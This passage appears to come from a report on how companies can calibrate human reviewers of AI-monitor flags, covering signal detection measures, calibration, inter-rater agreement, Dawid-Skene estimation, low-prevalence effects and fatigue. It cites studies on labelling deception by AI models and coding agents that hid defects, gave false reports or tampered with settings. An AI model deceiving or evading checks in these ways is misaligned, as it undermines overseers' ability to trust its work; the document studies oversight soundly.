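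Anchoring matters more in a queue where most flags are wrong. Suppose reading the monitor's reasons first leads the reviewer in the running example to confirm 88% of real cases instead of 80%, and 10% of harmless ones instead of 5%. She catches about seven more real cases and acts against 50 more harmless users. If a miss costs 1,000 units and a false positive costs 50, reading the reasons first saves about 7,200 units and adds 2,500. For a police referral, with the invented costs of 10 for a miss and 20 for a wrong referral, it saves about 72 units and adds 1,000.

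The reviewer in this example has lowered her criterion, the amount of evidence she requires before calling a case real, without getting better at telling real cases from harmless ones. A company that wants a lower criterion can ask for one openly and set it separately for bans and referrals.

A company can test its monitor's explanations by giving reviewers cases with known answers and deciding at random whether they see the explanations before judging, afterwards or never. It should report the results separately for cases where the monitor was right and where it was wrong, because an average could hide the harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongly confirmed cases from 5% to 10%, the company would need about 430 harmless cases in each group.

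Suppose the reviewer recorded an estimate of 20% before opening the monitor's verdict, and the monitor's score is 91%. She should first check whether the monitor's explanation includes a passage she overlooked or misunderstood, and revise her estimate if it does. If it includes only sentences she has already weighed, raising her estimate would count the same evidence twice. She should give a high score extra weight only if the company's records show that such scores are usually right for this kind of case.

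If the two figures still fall on opposite sides of an action threshold, a second reviewer who has seen neither figure should read the case. In the meantime, the company can temporarily limit the account, unless the threat is too urgent to wait.

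## Calibrating reviewers against known cases and each other

A second reader can settle one disputed case, but a company also needs to know why its reviewers disagree and which of them tend to be wrong. A reviewer may be unable to tell real cases from harmless ones, may tell them apart well but demand too much or too little evidence before confirming a flag, or may record probabilities that are more or less extreme than her knowledge justifies. These faults need different remedies. For example, more training in recognising threats won't help a reviewer who recognises them but dismisses them for lack of proof.

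### Discrimination and criterion

In signal detection theory, a reviewer's ability to tell real cases from false flags is separate from the amount of evidence she requires to confirm a flag. Green and Swets set out the theory in 1966, and *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) notes that Swets later showed it fits many kinds of diagnostic systems. Real cases give the reviewer more evidence on average than false flags do, but the two groups overlap. She confirms a flag when the evidence exceeds the amount she requires, called her criterion.

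Two numbers describe her. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average real case and the average harmless one, in units of the spread within each group. The criterion, *c*, is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where *H* is the true-positive rate and *F* the false-positive rate:

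*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84, 95% into 1.64 and 5% into −1.64. A positive *c* means the reviewer is strict about evidence, and a negative *c* means she is lenient.

The reviewer in the running example confirms 80% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones. Suppose a colleague confirms 95% and 20%, and both read the same 90 real flags and 1,000 harmless ones.

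| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases confirmed | 80% | 95% |
| Harmless cases confirmed | 5% | 20% |
| *d*′ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| *c* | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Real cases missed | 18 | about 5 |
| Harmless users acted against | 50 | 200 |

The two reviewers distinguish true cases from false ones equally well and differ only in how much evidence they require. If a miss costs 1,000 units and a false positive 50, the strict reviewer's errors total 20,500 units and the lenient reviewer's 14,500. With the earlier invented costs for a police referral, 10 for a miss and 20 for a wrong referral, the strict reviewer's errors total about 1,200 units and the lenient reviewer's about 4,000.

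The best criterion depends on the costs and on the mix of cases:

*c* = ln((C_FP / C_FN) × (harmless cases / real cases)) / *d*′

With the costs of 1,000 and 50, this gives a criterion of about −0.24, so the strict reviewer should relax a lot and the lenient one should tighten slightly. For a referral it gives about +1.25, which is far stricter than either reviewer's. A reviewer with that criterion would confirm only half of the real cases and 0.6% of the harmless ones. Reviewers therefore need a separate criterion for each measure, and a general instruction to "be more careful" could push them the wrong way.

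A manager who compared these two reviewers by accuracy could prefer either one, depending on the share of cases that are real. In the queue, where 8% of flags are real, the strict reviewer is right 94% of the time and the lenient one 81%. On a training set where 80% of cases are real, the strict reviewer scores 83% and the lenient one 92%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of an AI model that judges building damage from images, similarly warns that when a test contains many dangerous cases, a lenient criterion can raise accuracy even if discrimination has stayed the same or become worse.

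A low *d*′ is harder to fix. The untrained people in Bond and DePaulo's review had a *d*′ of only about 0.2. To catch 95% of lies, they would also have to call about 93% of true statements lies. Reviewers with a low *d*′ need better evidence, such as logs and an agent's written reasoning, or a better method of reading it.

The formulas assume that both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. If real cases vary more than harmless ones, a reviewer who only changes her criterion will also seem to change her *d*′. A company that has recorded probabilities, not just verdicts, can check the assumption by calculating *H* and *F* at several cut-offs for each reviewer.

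The way a company presents a case may also shift reviewers' criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes that AI overseers reject more correct work when they see a longer record of the steps that produced it, because each step adds something they can't verify. As a remedy, it proposes labeling each piece of evidence with the option it concerns. Human reviewers may react differently, but a company that lengthens its case files should check whether its reviewers have become stricter or more lenient.

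### Over- and underconfidence

A company can check a reviewer's probabilities in the same way as a monitor's scores. Suppose a reviewer has recorded estimates for 200 cases with known answers:

| Probability she recorded | Cases | Real cases | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 30% | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% |

She is overconfident in both directions, since her low estimates are too low and her high ones too high. An underconfident reviewer would have the opposite pattern, and perhaps 90% of the cases she rated at 70% would turn out to be real.

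The error in the last row could do the most harm. With the invented costs used earlier, a referral is better than a ban only above 79%, so this reviewer would recommend referring 40 cases for which a ban was the better choice on average. But with only 40 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, so the company should collect more cases before telling her to discount her own certainty.

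The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, sums up such a table in one number. It is the average squared difference, across all cases, between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for real, 0 for harmless). A perfect reviewer scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

This reviewer scores 0.185. She would have scored 0.171 if she had stated the actual share in each row, so overconfidence accounts for only about 0.014 of her score. Calibration training might remove that part. The rest comes from real and harmless cases that she could not tell apart, and it would fall only if she got better at distinguishing them.

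Brier scores from different queues aren't comparable. In the running example, a reviewer who answered "8%" to every flag would score 0.076, far better than 0.185, without distinguishing any case from another. The company should compare reviewers on the same cases, and compare each with someone who always states the base rate.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for testing them against known cases. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents whose work contained hidden defects. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a great deal. Many ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for reviewing an agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their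 accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Known answers are scarce, so companies often compare reviewers with each other instead. The obvious measure is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, but it says little when real cases are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 cases and each marks 50 as real, 25 of them the same ones:

| | Second reviewer: real | Second reviewer: harmless |
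|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: real | 25 | 25 |
| First reviewer: harmless | 25 | 925 |

They agree on 950 cases, or 95%. Yet if each had picked 50 cases at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5%, almost always because both had called a case harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *P*ₒ for the observed agreement and *P*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47

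A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A score of 0.47 more fairly describes two reviewers who both marked only 25 of the 75 cases that either marked.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be wider in real data. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed in 7,763 commercial recommendations. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement, so kappa was 0.29.

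Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on most cases, a problem Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. When nearly every case is harmless, chance agreement is close to 100%, and a handful of disagreements can push kappa to zero or below. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared human labels of rule-breaking by coding agents with those of an AI judge, Gemini-3-Flash. Kappa was 0.85 for improper reading of files. Agents seldom tampered with the system's settings, and kappa for that behavior was −0.01 despite high raw agreement.

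Some researchers therefore prefer other statistics. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which drop or change the correction for chance. In the example of 1,000 cases, PABAK is 0.90 and AC1 is 0.94. These figures overstate agreement for misuse review. AC1 would still be 0.89 if the two reviewers had each marked 50 cases as real with none in common. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures, which is safer. Publishing the whole two-by-two table is safer still, because readers can then see how many of the cases marked as real were marked by both reviewers.

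### How well people agree on deception

Several research groups asked people to label deception by AI models in 2026, and the labelers' agreement ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

In *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), two specialists in AI deception labelled a model's answers to 600 written scenarios, such as a request to advertise a fake discount. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labelled 100 answers about software projects. For *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) built a game in which one of four AI agents knows which room is deadly, and three people classified how that agent treated the others. *Lies We Can See* (2026) also used game records, from which people had to infer an impostor's intent. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 247 people recruited online judged conversations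 in which one AI agent tried to sway another.

| Raters | Material | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two deception specialists | 600 answers to scenarios | 92% | 0.84 |
| The same two, education only | 120 of those answers | 78% | 0.55 |
| Two annotators | 48 game records | – | 0.79 |
| Three annotators | 24 runs of the deadly-room game | – | 0.71 |
| Two researchers | 100 answers about software | 90–92% | – |
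| Pairs of online raters | What an agent did in 53 conversations | 68% | 0.27 |
| Pairs of online raters | Whether a reported false claim was one | 77% | 0.01 |

(The figure of 0.71 is Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters.)

Expertise and task difficulty could both help explain why specialists are at the top of the table and online raters at the bottom. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives some support for expertise. It compared new labels for texts from 14 research papers with those of the original human coders. Crowd workers' agreement with the original coders averaged 0.20, and language models' averaged 0.33. But the online raters in *Inter-Agent Influence* also had a harder job than the specialists in *DECOR*. The conversations they rated took 10 to 40 minutes to judge and were full of jargon about privacy law and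 code. In many of the *DECOR* scenarios, the prompt states the truth that the model is supposed to hide, for example that similar headphones sell for about $80, so the specialists could simply compare the answer with the prompt.

The mix of cases also explains part of the spread in kappa. Two reviewers who each confirm 80% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones, and whose errors are unrelated, agree 79% of the time if half the cases are real, with a kappa of 0.58. If 1% are real, they agree 90% of the time, but kappa is only 0.10. The specialists' mix favoured a high kappa, since 47% of the answers were deceptive. The online raters' kappa of 0.01 comes from a lopsided mix, because an AI scorer had already picked out the suspected false claims and raters accepted about 85% of them. Two people answering at random at that rate would have agreed on about three-quarters of the claims.

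For the same reason, the 90% agreement in *SWE-DeceptionBench* is hard to interpret. Kappa would be 0.80 if each researcher called half the answers deceptive, but 0.44 if each called nine-tenths deceptive.

The best-supported explanation is the rubric, the written rules for labelling. Agreement among the same specialists fell to 0.55 on education scenarios, even though 43% of those answers were deceptive, close to the overall share. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of telling deliberate vagueness from a teacher's ordinary simplification, which their rules did not distinguish clearly enough. In the deadly-room game, most disagreements between the annotators and the software that classified each run concerned two rules: who had first proposed sending another agent to the deadly room, and whether a harmful act still counted after the agent had later told the truth.

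Smith and colleagues read 48 cases in which raters had rejected the AI scorer's label. The scorer was plainly wrong in 12, and almost all the other disagreements came from ambiguous rules. For instance, the scorer counted any offer by an agent to change its proposal, while raters independently stopped counting such offers once the other agent had rejected the proposal. Another sentence in the instructions might have settled that question, which hiring more expert raters would not have done.

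### The calibration cycle

A company starts by writing down its rules, with examples of what does and doesn't count under each one. For deception by coding agents, the two versions of the refund-test case from the previous section would make a good pair. The rules should also specify whether a later correction cancels an earlier lie. The examples have to match the definitions, because in *Inter-Agent Influence* the examples were slightly broader, and the AI scorer followed them while people followed the definitions.

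Next, two reviewers read some of the same cases without seeing each other's answers. In the running example, it is better to reread all 122 confirmed cases and a random 200 of the 968 dismissals than a random tenth of all flags. The random tenth would be 109 cases, only about nine of them real, which is too few to learn much from. The second reader should not know whether a case was confirmed or dismissed. When estimating totals, each reread dismissal should count about five times.

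Both reviewers have to record their answers before they talk, so that their agreement can be measured before discussion affects it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery by language models, three annotators labelled conversations independently, discussed their disagreements and then finalised their labels. Pairs of final labels matched 94% of the time, but the paper cautions that this figure doesn't measure how reliably the annotators judged on their own.

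A third person then adjudicates the disagreements. Casey and colleagues used a good procedure for this when their three AI judges could not produce a majority. The adjudicator records the decision, the rule it rests on and the reason. The decision can settle a case that has no majority but cannot overrule a majority, and the original votes stay on file. A company can copy most of this and add each new ruling to its rubric as an example. An adjudicated answer is still only one more person's opinion, though. If the company later treats these answers as the truth, it will mark down any reviewer who was right when the adjudicator was wrong.

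Planted cases give a firmer standard because the company knows the answer in advance. It can use transcripts that its own staff wrote or old cases that outside evidence later settled, such as one where a client confirmed a penetration tester's contract. (A later section covers using planted cases to test the monitor and everything after it.) The set should include harmless cases that look alarming and harmful ones that look routine, since obvious threats alone would give everyone a high *d*′. Reviewers should know that the company plants cases but not which ones they are. The software must stop a planted case before anyone acts on it, because a correct decision to escalate could otherwise send police to an invented address.

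A small set of known cases gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted real cases has a measured rate of 80%, but her true rate could be from about 58% to 92%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range is about 71% to 87%. If she catches all 20 in the smaller set, *d*′ comes out infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity* (2026) uses a common correction for this, which adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 98%.

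Each reviewer then gets feedback on the specific fault in her results, because a single score combining *d*′, *c* and confidence calibration would not show her what to change. A reviewer with a low *d*′ should go through the cases she got wrong and find the evidence she missed. A reviewer whose *c* is too high or too low should see the error costs and the threshold they imply. An overconfident reviewer should see her own reliability table.

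The company repeats the cycle at regular intervals, and whenever it changes the rules, the monitor or the measures it can take. Each round needs cases that reviewers have not seen in training. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used unseen cases to test AI judges. Two people labelled 60 items, and the researchers developed the judge's instructions on half of them and held back the other half until the instructions were final. A judge passed only if it reached a kappa of 0.70 on both halves and people rejected no more than 15% of its findings of lying. Companies could require new human reviewers to pass a similar test, with more than 30 items in each half.

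### Error rates without known answers

Planted cases take time to write, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate people's error rates from ordinary cases without known answers, and tried it on anaesthetists' assessments of patients. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the steps. The method starts with a guess at each case's answer, such as the majority vote. It then calculates how often each reviewer would be right and wrong if those guesses were correct. It uses these rates to calculate a new probability for every case, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more reliable, and repeats the process until the numbers stop changing.

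With at least three reviewers, the company can estimate the base rate and each reviewer's two error rates without knowing the correct answer to any case. With two reviewers, there are five unknowns. Two yes-or-no votes can combine in four ways, and because the shares of those four patterns add up to 100%, they provide only three independent facts. With three reviewers, there are seven unknowns and seven independent facts. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three reviewers are enough, provided that each reviewer's votes carry some information and that their errors are independent, meaning that one reviewer's mistake on a case doesn't make another's more likely.

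The results can differ from a majority vote. Suppose two reviewers like the lenient one above confirm a flag, and one like the strict reviewer dismisses it. The majority vote confirms the flag, but the probability that the case is real is about 30%, because the lenient reviewers confirm a fifth of harmless cases and only 8% of flags are real. In a simulation with three annotators per item who missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that majority voting recovered 79% of the true labels and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88%.

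The method fails when reviewers share a bias. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 harmless flags are violent fiction, and all three reviewers confirm them because the same trainer taught them to treat such fiction as planning. Their agreement counts as evidence that the cases are real, so the method overestimates the base rate and underestimates everyone's false-positive rate. A new reviewer who correctly dismissed the fiction would appear less reliable than the other three.

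Even partial overlap matters. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs an example with three AI annotators, two of which share training data and therefore mistakes. The calculation starts from each annotator's correct error rates and still picks the wrong label, because it counts the similar pair as two separate witnesses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the effect in a panel of nine AI judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth

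*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Here *r* was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. Nobody seems to have published the figure for human reviewers of AI flags. If it were 0.4, three reviewers would be worth 1.7 independent votes.

According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, medical tests share errors when they measure the same substance, or when mild disease is hard for all of them to detect. Reviewers likewise share errors when they have all read the monitor's explanation first, or when a case is subtle enough to fool any of them. Statistical models can allow for shared errors, but the analyst has to know which tests or reviewers err together. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that if the analyst assumes nothing about this, the votes yield only a range of possible error rates.

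The method is still worth using. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but that it was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth, which is what a company does when it scores everyone against its most senior reviewer. A company can combine the approaches by running Dawid and Skene's method on ordinary cases and planting cases of the kinds where it suspects a shared bias, such as fiction.

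### Whether the training lasts

No published trial has followed reviewers of AI flags after calibration training, so the evidence comes from other kinds of judgement. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability estimates in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each one. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others. A reviewer who has learned to judge threats of violence may therefore need separate feedback on judging coding agents.

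Forecasting research offers the best evidence that gains from training can last. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, studied four years of tournaments in which volunteers estimated the chances of political events. In each year, less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training. But these forecasters kept practising and eventually learned how every question turned out, whereas reviewers seldom learn whether a user they dismissed was dangerous. Without planted cases, reviewers may get no feedback on their misses.

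Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) combined 30 studies of lie-detection training in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* and found a small to medium gain in accuracy. People got better at recognising lies but not truths. Feedback alone had only a small effect, while training that focused on what people say rather than how they behave had a larger one. This is a reason to teach reviewers to check claims against records.

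Feedback to health professionals is the closest match to a company's routine for calibrating reviewers. Ivers and colleagues (2012) found in their review, *Audit and Feedback*, that telling health professionals how their practice compared with a standard typically raised compliance by about 4 percentage points. Feedback worked better when it was repeated, came from a supervisor or colleague, and included a specific target. A company should expect modest gains from each round of feedback and budget for continued rounds.

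### Disagreement to remove and disagreement to keep

Calibration can make reviewers agree by teaching them all the same mistake, so a company should find out why they disagree before it tries to reduce the disagreement.

*Exposía* (2026), a study of how people grade academic writing, traces low chance-corrected agreement to three sources: rare categories, groups of raters with different standards, and unclear rules. The pattern of votes helps distinguish them. If one reviewer confirms twice as many flags as another from the same queue, their criteria probably differ. If both confirm the same number but choose different cases, at least one of them is poor at telling real violations from false alarms. If the disputes cluster in one type of case, as they did with education in *DECOR*, the rule is probably unclear. Some disagreement is also related to reviewers' language and culture, which a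 later section examines.

When two reviewers disagree about a case, a company can look for the cause by giving both the same evidence. Suppose one reviewer dismissed a flag on a coding agent's false report because she missed the note about skipping tests. She will probably change her mind once she reads it, which would show that the disagreement came from her oversight. More evidence won't help if the reviewers agree on the facts but disagree about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case, as in the earlier example of a police referral. The people responsible for the company's policy should settle that question once for all such cases, instead of leaving it to individual reviewers.

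Other disputes remain even with more evidence and clearer rules, because reasonable people read the same words differently. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every case has one true answer, so it treats reviewers who are persistently in the minority as incompetent. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that the method turned genuine disagreements about whether chatbot conversations were safe into near-certain verdicts of "unsafe".

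In such cases the company should record the split with the decision. If six of ten reviewers read a message as a threat and four as a joke, the company still has to choose a measure, and the split is a reason to choose a reversible one. Whoever hears the user's appeal should see the four dissenting opinions, because a file marked only "confirmed" would suggest more certainty than the reviewers had.

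## Rare cases, heavy queues and tired reviewers

Calibration measures how a reviewer judges a set of known cases, but her judgement can change when she returns to a queue where most flags are false. When real cases are rare, people tend to miss a larger share of them, although in some conditions they start to see cases where there are none. Long shifts and heavy queues cause further errors.

### When real cases are rare

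In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching a series of images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that this low-prevalence effect also occurs with mammograms, baggage X-rays and driving hazards. The effect can be much larger when targets are even rarer. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

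*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much stricter about what counted as a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies. Professionals were affected about as much as novices.

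Some of this strictness is sensible because the best criterion rises as real cases become rarer, but the best criterion also depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. At the running example's best criterion of about −0.24, the reviewer misses about 6 of the 90 real cases. If she accounts for rarity but treats both errors as equally bad, her criterion rises to about +0.97 and she misses 35. The number of harmless users she acts against falls from about 157 to 14, but the total cost of her errors rises from 14,000 units to 36,000.

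Inattention may also contribute to misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

In the closest test to a review queue, Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people 300 emails to handle in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because a better automatic filter leaves fewer attacks for people to find and so makes people worse at finding them.

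A monitor that only selects cases for review has the opposite effect, because it raises the share of real cases from 0.01% of conversations to 8% of the queue. The paradox returns if the company acts automatically on the highest-scoring flags. In the earlier example, 40 of the top 60 flags were real cases. Removing those 60 flags would leave the reviewer with 50 real cases among about 1,030 flags, or 5%.

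### When the category widens

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of those shown, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening.

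One of the seven experiments used text. In it, 84 students approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from 33% to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while the students whose mix stayed the same did not. In the experiments with dots, neither warning people about the change nor paying them to stay consistent prevented the effect.

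A reviewer affected in this way would start to confirm flags on angry jokes and dark fiction that she would have dismissed a month earlier. She would miss fewer real cases but act against more harmless users.

The two effects conflict, and feedback seems to explain much of the difference. People who are told after each case whether they were right mostly hear that "no" was correct, which teaches them that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found a significantly larger shift towards strictness with this feedback than without it. People who get no feedback notice only that they rarely say "yes", and may begin to doubt their standard.

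Judgments of medical images depend on feedback in the same way. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, volunteers judging skin lesions became stricter at low prevalence when they received feedback. Without it they became slightly more lenient, but the change was not statistically significant. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* adds the condition that feedback determines the direction of the shift when people do not already know how rare the targets are. Telling reviewers that 8% of flags are real, as an earlier section recommended, may therefore make them stricter. Companies should still give reviewers the figure, together with the error costs.

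Reviewers of AI flags learn about their false positives through successful appeals but seldom learn about their misses. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to call mammograms abnormal. Feedback that comes mainly from appeals would presumably have the opposite effect and make reviewers too reluctant to confirm flags.

As far as is known, no published study has tested either effect on chatbot conversations or agent transcripts. The low-prevalence effect has some support from security work, in the email study and in *When experience does not promote expertise*, where security professionals failed to spot rare fake IDs. The closest evidence for the widening of categories is the student experiment, which comes from the researchers who first described the effect.

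### Attention over a shift

In Norman Mackworth's experiment, people watched a clock hand and responded to its occasional jumps. Performance on such tasks declines over time. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline in the first 15. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports a decline after only eight minutes in very demanding conditions.

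The decline mainly raises the number of misses, but it may be smaller in case review because a flagged conversation stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, whereas someone watching a clock can miss a jump by looking away for a second. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* also points out that many laboratory tasks are boring and undemanding, so their results may not carry over to an office. There is little evidence from security alerts. In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) built a new test because the only published ones belonged to the United States Air Force and no longer resembled network defense work.

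A large study of real work did not find the expected decline. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 specialists who read more than a million women's mammograms. As the specialists worked through a batch, they got faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they found. The researchers conclude that well-established laboratory findings may not apply directly to real workplaces.

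The table shows how each kind of change would affect the reviewer in the running example, who starts with a *d*′ (her ability to tell real cases from harmless ones) of 2.5 and a criterion of +0.4. The sizes of the changes are invented. The last two columns use the earlier costs of 1,000 for a miss and 50 for a false positive, and of 10 and 20 for a police referral.

| Change | Real cases missed, of 90 | Harmless users acted against, of 1,000 | Cost at 1,000 and 50 | Cost at 10 and 20 |
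|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 50 | 20,500 | 1,200 |
| Criterion rises by 0.5, as when targets are rare | 33 | 16 | 34,000 | 650 |
| Criterion falls by 0.5, as when the category widens | 8 | 126 | 14,000 | 2,600 |
| *d*′ falls to 2.0, as when attention fails | 25 | 80 | 29,000 | 1,900 |

A shift in criterion can reduce the total error cost by chance if the reviewer was already too strict or too lenient, but a loss of attention increases both kinds of error, so it raises the total cost however that cost is measured.

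### When more review makes things worse

The threshold formulas in an earlier section assumed that a reviewer is equally accurate however many cases she reads. Turan (*Oversight Has a Capacity*, 2026) simulated what happens when her accuracy depends on her caseload. The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or releasing software. Turan labelled 83 as dangerous enough to need a person's approval or to be blocked. A monitor gave each action a risk score, and actions above a cut-off waited for the reviewer.

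The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches a set capacity. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. If the monitor sends her too few actions, dangerous ones go through unreviewed, but if it sends too many, she tires and approves dangerous ones.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed when fewest dangerous ones get through | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
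|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 does best when she reads 80 of the 125 actions, and about 35 dangerous ones get through. If she reads all 125, about 47 get through.

No human reviewers took part in this study. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the finding that reviewing everything is worse follows largely from that assumption. Turan also reports that three reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky (a kappa of 0.52), but these reviewers were AI personas, created by telling a language model to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. The simulation shows that more review can reduce safety if reviewers tire in roughly this way, but a company can't use it to work out how much review would be too much for its own reviewers.

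Hiring more reviewers or giving them better breaks might do as much good as raising the threshold so that they review less. If the company doubles the capacity from 25 to 50 and still reviews everything, 39% of dangerous actions get through, slightly fewer than the 42% at the best setting for a capacity of 25.

A company can account for fatigue when setting its review threshold by including the effect of each review on the reviewer's attention. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 flags a day, eight of them real, and each additional flag lowers her chance of catching each real case by a tenth of a percentage point. If a miss counts as a loss of 1,000 units, one more flag adds an expected loss of 8 units from extra misses, plus 1 unit for her time. The review threshold rises from 0.4% to about 1.4%, so many low-scoring flags that seemed worth reading before no longer are.

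### How much to read, and in what order

The best evidence for a cap on cases per shift comes from hospitals. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 8,062 images read by ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Major errors appeared in 2% of reports from the last two hours of a shift, compared with 1% of earlier reports. A study of 2.9 million examinations also linked long shifts and high volumes to more major errors. These findings are associations, and cases that arrive late in a shift may differ from earlier ones, but the findings support limiting hours and volume.

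Nobody has published a safe limit on how many AI flags a reviewer can handle per shift. A company can look for its own limit by planting test cases at random points in the day and comparing early results with late ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, it needs about 290 planted cases of actual deception or misuse in each period, so it will have to combine results from the whole team over several months. The limit should also reflect reading time, because one agent transcript can take as long to read as twenty short conversations.

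When there are more flags than the reviewers can read, the company should rank them by expected loss and not by the monitor's score alone. Expected loss is the probability that a flag is real times the harm of missing it. A death threat with a 5% chance of being real and a harm of 1,000 has an expected loss of 50, while a suspected spammer with a 40% chance and a harm of 5 has an expected loss of 2. If the threat takes 20 minutes to read and the spam takes two, the threat still comes first, because its expected loss per minute of review is 2.5 and the spam's is 1. The argument for this ranking is only arithmetic, and none of the studies described here tested it on reviewers.

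If a reviewer reads cases strictly from most to least probable, real cases become steadily rarer during the shift, much as unethical proposals did for the students in the experiment by Levari and colleagues. She may start to confirm weak cases late in the day, or dismiss everything because she knows the list is sorted. A company can avoid this by choosing the day's cases by expected loss, putting urgent threats first and shuffling the rest.

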